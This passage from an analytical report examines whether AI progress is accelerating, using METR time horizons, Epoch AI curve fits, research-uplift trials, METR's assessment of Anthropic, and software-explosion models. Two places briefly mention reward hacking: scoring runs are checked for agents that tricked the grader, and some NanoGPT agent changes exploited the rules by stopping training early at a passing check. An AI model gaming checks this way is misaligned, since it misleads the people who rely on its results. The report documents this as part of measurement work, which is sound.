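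METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it tricked the scoring program. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

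log(P/(1−P)) = a − b log₂T

P is the chance of success and T is the human time in minutes. The number a reflects the model's success on very short tasks, and b reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At P = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is

H = 2^(a/b)

With a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, for example, H is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would have an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes.

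A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

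The formula has the same ambiguity as chess ratings. The horizon H is an exponential of a/b, so if H doubles at regular intervals, a/b rises linearly. To examine what the horizon measures, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI directly from the results. Difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

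They also gave each AI an ability score, and after rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's published time horizons almost exactly. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on its tasks, even where the horizon in minutes is misleading. The chart's exponential trend corresponds to roughly linear growth in the ability score.

### The seven-month doubling and the faster trend

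Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives GPT-2's time horizon as two seconds. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The recent trend became steeper, but the long-run trend stayed the same, partly because METR had to reuse its old figures for the earliest models.

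| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in the later periods, so the speed-up is not just a result of the new tasks. But the choice of tasks affects the size of the speed-up. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

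The next table follows the horizon from GPT-4 to the latest models. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January update.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
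| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | not available |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra does not take that figure literally, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks.

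When a model rarely fails, there is little evidence about how long a task would have to be for it to fail half the time. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those. METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed much longer tasks. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

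Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more as fewer tasks remain that are hard for the models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

METR's newest task set includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

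The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the times humans take to complete tasks, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time still changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope.

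An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. If measured horizons rose from 5 minutes to 40 hours (8.9 doublings) but the true final horizon was 20 hours (7.9 doublings), the true doubling time would be 13% longer than the measured one.

### A steeper exponential after a break

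*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of possible growth curves. It fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a flexible curve just because it fits past data.

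On the first three measures, a single straight line from 2023 onward did worse than curves that allow progress to speed up. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This faster improvement is a steeper straight line in the ECI but a faster exponential in the time horizon, because Epoch AI fitted its lines to the logarithm of the time horizon.

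This is good evidence that progress sped up in about 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, but weaker evidence about the shape of growth since then. Several curves that keep accelerating predicted each measure nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The candidate curves also did not include ordinary hyperbolic growth of the time horizon. The "hyperbolic" option made the logarithm of the horizon a hyperbola, which is far more explosive, so the fact that it did not predict best is little evidence against ordinary hyperbolic growth.

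Kwa and colleagues fitted linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves to the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either alternative. But most reasoning models came out after that, so the result mainly describes the older, slower trend.

### A smooth acceleration

Doubling times may instead have been shrinking all along, with no particular break. The AI 2027 scenario's time-horizon forecast assumes such a trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's figures of 196, 131 and 89 days for successively later starting dates also look like steady acceleration.

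A single change in the growth rate would produce much the same figures, because the period since 2023 includes some of the slow years before reasoning models, so its average lies between the old rate and the new one. Jonas Moss argued in a February 2026 post, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, that METR's data are not enough to distinguish between the possible trajectories.

Data from 2026 provide a better test because the two explanations predict different doubling times for that year. The doubling time should have stayed near its 2024–2025 level if there was a single break, but should by now be well below 89 days if the acceleration is smooth. The latest reported figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. A rough calculation from individual models gives a similar result. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from 12 hours to 40 between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which is 1.7 doublings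 in seven months, or one every four months.

The two numbers don't show a further acceleration, but they don't rule one out either, because METR changed its tasks between the measurements and the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the true doubling time could be little more than two months. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in an assessment of Anthropic, estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

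If that estimate is right, the pace has risen at least twice, which a single break cannot explain. But two rises do not show that growth is accelerating smoothly, because a series of new training methods could cause several separate breaks.

### New training methods and the choice of tasks

Reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their efforts. The acceleration could therefore be real but limited to these kinds of tasks.

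WeirdML gives some support to this view. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not specifically trained them for these conditions. But the data include only about a year from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change of slope.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons of very different lengths. It has also started testing work that calls for judgement. In one task, METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra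 at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

These results show that models are weaker at such work, but one round of tests cannot show how fast they are improving at it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives some evidence on this point by comparing horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work with horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

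Two time horizons can differ greatly in length and still grow at the same rate. If both double every 3.6 months, one that is 33 times shorter is about 18 months behind. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend in the charts. This is stronger evidence against that trend than the gap is. But four months is a short period, and Naam compared the internal horizon with an extrapolation, not with METR's measurements of the same models.

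A faster trend driven by new training methods may not last. If a developer spends a growing share of its compute on reinforcement learning, its models may improve unusually fast while that share is rising and more slowly once it stops. Over a few years, a temporary speedup and a lasting one would both look like a steeper exponential. Overall, the evidence that progress sped up in about 2024 is strong for tasks with checkable answers and weak for other kinds of work.

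### How a time horizon can become infinite

Some curves fitted to the time horizon reach infinity at a finite date. An infinite horizon would be less remarkable than it sounds. Ord compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before it fails, which is infinite for a machine that is 100% reliable.

Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, and that this chance falls in a straight line to zero over five years:

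| Year | Chance of failure per hour | 50% time horizon | Success on a 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 69 hours | 90.5% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 350 hours | 98.0% |
| 4.9 | 0.02% | 3,500 hours | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The time horizon follows an exact hyperbola, with p = 2, even though the underlying improvement is linear. Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity", the physics term for an infinity that disappears when the same thing is measured differently, such as the one at the edge of a black hole. Reliability and time horizon are not "similar" measures in Ord's sense because reliability has a maximum, so the time horizon can go to infinity while reliability stays finite.

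METR's formula can produce an infinite horizon in the same way. If longer tasks stop being harder for a model, b falls to zero and H = 2^(a/b) becomes infinite for any positive a. An infinite 50% horizon requires only that the model succeed at least half the time at any task length. An infinite horizon at every success rate would mean the model completes this kind of task reliably at any length.

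Such a model could still be bad at learning from a few examples, continuing to learn on the job or having original ideas, none of which the tasks test. Another model might do the same work with far less compute, or solve much harder problems. Ord also doubts that an infinite horizon would shorten development cycles much, because the time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how fast it works.

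### Feedback or more inputs

Benchmark scores alone cannot establish why progress accelerated. Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months in 2024, developers used more compute to run their models, relied more on reinforcement learning and trained models to reason at length. Together, these changes could have caused the acceleration even if AI did not contribute to the research.

The same problem arises even when every measurement is accurate. Suppose a model's score depends on effective compute, which had been growing 15-fold a year because training compute grew fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If effective compute starts to grow 45-fold a year, training compute may be growing 15-fold or efficiency ninefold, and the benchmark curve would be identical in either case. If efficiency was responsible, AI systems might have done the extra research, or the company might have hired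 more people and given them more chips for experiments.

A curve that does not accelerate is no easier to interpret, because growing help from AI could be making up for slower growth in other inputs.

Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated" progress, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from compute or other inputs. Benchmark trends can help test the first condition. The second requires evidence from inside the research process, such as how much of the work AI does and how long the same work would have taken without it.

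## Experiments and company records on research productivity

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up research is to give people the same kind of work with and without AI and compare the results. The best tests assign AI at random, so that the harder tasks do not all end up in one group.

### Randomised trials

METR ran a trial with open-source software developers in early 2025. It chose at random which issues, such as bugs to fix, the developers could use AI on. According to Kwa (2026), they took about 20% longer on average when they could use AI, yet they thought it had cut their time by about 20%.

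The slowdown finding is out of date, since the developers used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and many had little experience with AI tools. Their misjudgement of their own speed still matters, because much of the newer evidence consists of similar self-estimates.

METR collected new data on developers for a follow-up, which it discussed in February 2026. According to Kwa, AI was by then so useful that developers' preference for it ruled out another randomised trial. If developers withhold the tasks they least want to do without AI, a trial will underestimate AI's effect. Suppose that AI makes half of a developer's tasks three times as fast and doesn't affect the other half. It makes the work as a whole 1.5 times as fast, but if the developer withholds the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured speed-up is zero.

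Comparing two AI models avoids this problem, because nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

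This is good evidence that the newer model helps more on this task, but it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. For example, if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. METR also counted only active human time, so the saving is in labour, not necessarily in calendar time. The task has a single number to improve, which suits AI better than most research does.

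### What agents achieve alone

In July 2026, METR (2026) measured how well agents do research without human help, using the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public competition, people try to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, competitors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

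METR's measure is the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets, so with a horizon of $3,000, an agent would be the better choice for a $1,000 project and a person for a $10,000 one.

To work out what human progress cost, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them. They estimated that six of those records, which together gave a 9.8% gain, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind each record, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

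This cost stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In Jones's equation, that implies a β close to 0, so ideas were hardly getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the data cover only one doubling of speed. Up to about the nineteenth record, a 1% gain had cost only about $200, mainly because competitors were adopting techniques already invented elsewhere. The estimate excludes the cost of inventing them.

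METR then had agents running six models start from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each for model use and chips. Training times vary by chance, so an agent can mistake a lucky run for an improvement. When METR repeated the measurements, the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

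The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes exploited the rules, for example by stopping training at the first check where the model reached the target. The maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. Opus 4.8's horizon is $3,300 if a 1% gain costs $2,500, but $120 if that gain costs $1,000 and $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The size of the agents' gains is more certain. Competitors had cut training time by 57% since the nineteenth record, and METR concludes that agents working alone would have added very little to that. People working with agents might do much better, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

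Anthropic reports far larger gains on a task that looks similar, in which Claude speeds up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Code that a person can speed up that much in a day must contain many easy improvements, whereas a day of human work on NanoGPT speeds up training by about half a percent.

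### Why agents gain quickly and then stall

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a simple explanation for both results. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples but pick slowly, while an agent picks quickly but can reach only the low ones. Let q be the share of apples within the agent's reach. The share still on the tree is then

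q e^(−bx_H − ax_A) + (1−q) e^(−bx_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and b and a are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose 30% of the apples are within reach and the agent finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do (q = 0.3, a = 1, b = 0.1).

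| Amount spent | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 29% | 26% |
| 4 | 29% | 33% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% |

People overtake the agent once both have spent about 3.4, the expenditure horizon in this example. Further spending on the agent achieves almost nothing. For the same reason, running an agent twice gives less than twice the benefit of running it once.

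The cheapest plan is to use the agent first, stop after spending about 1.35 units, and then pay people. The agent will have found 22% of the improvements, which would have cost 2.5 units in human work. People then find the rest at their old pace, about 10% of whatever remains for each unit spent. The agent moves progress ahead once without permanently speeding it up. In most other models of AI research, progress speeds up permanently because AI either multiplies human effort or fully replaces it.

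How much an agent can improve also depends on how much work has already been done. The agent in the example can find 30% of all the improvements if no one has looked for them before, but only 11% are left for it to find if people have already spent 10. NanoGPT had already been heavily optimized, and earlier agents had contributed to the code that METR's agents started from.

Early AI contributions mostly fit this pattern. Two AI-assisted changes to the speedrun gained about 1% each, one by replacing slow loops with faster library calls. Muon, a training method that people invented during the competition, gained 21% and has since been used to train much larger models. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on similar code for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together gained 11%. Karpathy called the changes real but not groundbreaking.

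A new generation of agents can reach higher, so each release may bring another jump. The process sustains itself if

(density of improvements just above the agent's reach) × (extra reach that each improvement gives the next agent) > 1

If the product is 0.5, each generation gains half as much new reach as the last, as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains. If it is 1.5, each generation gains 1.5 times as much as the last, but only while the tree stays equally dense. Frequent releases could make a series of jumps look like smooth acceleration.

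The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and the help that agents give to human researchers. That help could be the larger effect for now. Measuring it requires data on how a whole company works.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to collect such data is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

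METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

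*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI contributes about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR thinks other causes played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

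Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors move faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left both its own researchers and Anthropic's uncertain. The figure still deserves some weight as the judgement of independent experts who saw the data.

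Tadepalli, who made the most recent estimate of r, objects that METR's explanation leaves out an important input. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

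AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive to double the pace through labour alone. If research compute also doubled relative to its previous path, making researchers twice as productive would be enough, and AI would account for only about half of the speed-up. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is less than 50% once research compute is counted.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was an indirect cause of everything achieved with those chips. But self-sustaining acceleration means acceleration with outside inputs held fixed, so Tadepalli's accounting is the right one for judging whether acceleration is self-sustaining.

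Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

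The difference matters because a doubling caused by AI is roughly what Anthropic's safety policy defines as dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic has since told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

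METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which weakens this finding. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not extend to research that depends more on judgement.

### Company records and surveys

Anthropic has published more about its internal use of AI than other developers. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Code merged per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024. By Kwa's account, it was 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

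Anthropic says the eightfold rise "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. AI can write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. In METR's early trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per issue when they could use AI. Engineers also take on work that would not otherwise have been worth doing. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, so probably nobody would have done it without Claude.

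Anthropic has also tested models on research decisions. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's answer in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. These figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly. The rise from one model to the next is more informative, although it depends on Claude as the judge.

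In a separate experiment, Anthropic had agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision. The agents recovered 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The apple-picking model would predict this result for a well-defined problem that few people had worked on.

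OpenAI has disclosed less about its productivity. The roughly monthly doubling in its researchers' use of coding agents measures an input, not results.

Surveys are the weakest evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would produce without any AI, and the median answer was about 4 times as much. The Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, also gives a figure of about 4. In METR's survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers, the figure was about 2. Since then, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff have informally reported gains of about 12 times with unreleased models.

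METR has criticised such a survey before. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Another reason for caution is that the developers in METR's trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect.

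According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having every technical employee work four times as fast without them, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. An employee could sincerely report a fourfold gain after thinking mainly of the tasks where AI helps most.

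### Faster coding, faster research and faster capability growth

The figures of 8, 4 and 2 differ partly because they measure different things. Code is one part of a researcher's work, researchers are one input to software progress, and software progress is one source of growth in effective compute. At each step, the gain shrinks because other inputs have not sped up.

Kwa estimates the gain in research labour from the increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, an eightfold increase in code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Varying the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 changes the estimate only from 2.75 to 2.91.

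An eightfold rise in the amount of code implies a similar gain in productivity whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work, because the amount of code already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, they would spend less time on it as it got easier, so the rise would mean that AI had made coding 23 times as fast and freed many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of their time on it, and AI need only have made coding about 5 times as fast.

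Code quality matters more. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, and AI helps less with the most important code, the gain falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, which counts only help with coding. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

By Greenblatt's formula, if labour becomes 2.5 times as productive and research compute stays on its old path, algorithmic efficiency grows about 1.7 times as fast (2.5^0.55).

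Growth in effective compute also depends on training compute. Suppose efficiency had been growing tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, and training compute fivefold. In natural logarithms these rates are 2.3 and 1.6, and effective compute grows at their sum, 3.9. Raising the efficiency rate by a factor of 1.7 increases the sum to 5.4, only 1.4 times the old rate.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow 2.7 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. That would require a sixfold increase in labour.

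| Quantity | Speed-up implied by the code records | Speed-up needed to double capability growth |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | not estimated |
| Research labour | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Growth of effective compute | 1.4 times | 2 times |

Cotra makes a similar backward calculation with labour and compute weighted equally, and concludes that labour must have sped up by a factor of 4 to 9. She then raises the figure to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

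Several things could explain the gap between the two columns. The code records end in mid-2026, before Anthropic had its latest models. AI may now help a great deal with work other than coding. Extra research compute may explain part of the gap, as Tadepalli argues, or the true acceleration may be nearer the lower end of METR's range. The gap is a reason to doubt any single figure, including the figure of 2.

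According to the Mythos Preview system card, the effect of AI is "well short of" doubling overall progress, although staff reported a fourfold gain in output. By the same arithmetic, a real fourfold gain in labour would make efficiency grow 2.1 times as fast and effective compute 1.7 times as fast. The two statements are therefore hard to reconcile if "progress" means software, and easier if it means capability as a whole.

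### Whether the doubled pace will last

METR's main figure compares the average pace in two periods, so it does not show how the pace changed during the past year. Three different paths would have produced the same average of 1.9. The pace could have jumped to 1.9 at once and stayed there. It could have risen steadily from 1 to 2.8 and still be rising. Or it could have jumped to 2.8 and gradually fallen back to 1 as agents used up the improvements within their reach. The next table shows the total progress on each path, measured in years of progress at the pre-October 2025 pace.

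| Time since October 2025 | Jump that lasts | Steady rise | Jump that fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 18 months | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 24 months | 3.8 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

After six months, the lasting jump and the steady rise differ by less than a quarter of a year's progress. If the AECI had been gaining 10 points a year, the gap would be about 2 points, which is easy to miss with only a few models to measure. A year later, the gap would be several times as large.

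Anthropic's unreleased models provide some early evidence that the pace of improvement has increased. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump in level at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, ruled out a single jump. There are too few recent models to tell whether the pace is still rising.

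Even a pace that held at twice its old level would be informative. In Jones's equation, faster progress means that ideas become harder to find sooner, so the effect of a one-off gain in labour wears off. If r and λ are both 1 and efficiency had been tripling each year, then one year after a single boost that doubled its growth rate, efficiency would be growing only 1.2 times as fast as before the boost. To keep the growth rate doubled, research effort would have to grow ninefold each year instead of threefold. If staff and research compute kept growing at their old rates, AI would have to supply the additional factor of three every year.

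A pace that stayed at 2 would thus suggest that AI's contribution was still growing. It would not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because Anthropic's compute and staff are growing too.

Several measurements would help to separate these possibilities:

- AECI scores for successive half-years, including unreleased models and dated by when each model finished training. A rising slope would favour continuing acceleration, and a falling one would favour a jump that fades.
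- Separate records of research compute, training compute and research staff, which would show how much of the acceleration remains once those inputs are accounted for.
- Repeats of METR's fixed-task trial with each new model. If every generation made people 1.8 times as fast as the one before, the gain in labour would be compounding on that kind of task. If the ratio fell towards 1, it would be levelling off.
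- Expenditure horizons for people and agents working together, on problems that earlier agents had not already picked over.

A company could also run the test needed to check the theory by keeping one research group's staff and compute constant for a year while giving it each new model as soon as it was ready. If the group's progress kept accelerating, better AI would be the most likely cause. The group would have to work on problems that matter for building the next model, because faster progress on anything else would not help AI improve itself.

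## Calibrated simulations and expert forecasts

Jones's equation gives thresholds, but predicting dates and speeds requires values for its parameters. Several groups have supplied these since 2025. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so some groups run their models thousands of times with different values and count how often each outcome occurs. The resulting percentages depend heavily on the ranges of values they choose.

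### A software explosion on fixed compute

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates how much progress would follow if AI took over all of a company's AI research while compute stayed constant. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so it has 900 times as much research labour.

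The model is Jones's equation with two inputs to research, AI labour L and experimental compute E:

R = L^α E^(1−α), with L proportional to A

Since E is constant, a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by α%. In the terms used for partial automation, α is s, and progress accelerates if rα is above 1. Each doubling of software takes

2^(λα(1/(rα) − 1))

times as long as the one before. Four inputs determine the results:

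| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Strength of the loop, rα | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁶ |
| Return to extra simultaneous labour, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Forethought compares several ways of estimating the initial speed-up. In one survey, five AI researchers expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, and their average corresponds to about 10 times for software alone. Forethought's equation gives about 15, the product of two factors. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3). Thinking 30 times as fast has a larger effect, a factor of 5.5 (30^0.5), because it does not duplicate anyone's work. Forethought chose a middle value of 8, lower than most of these estimates, partly because weaker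 AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements.

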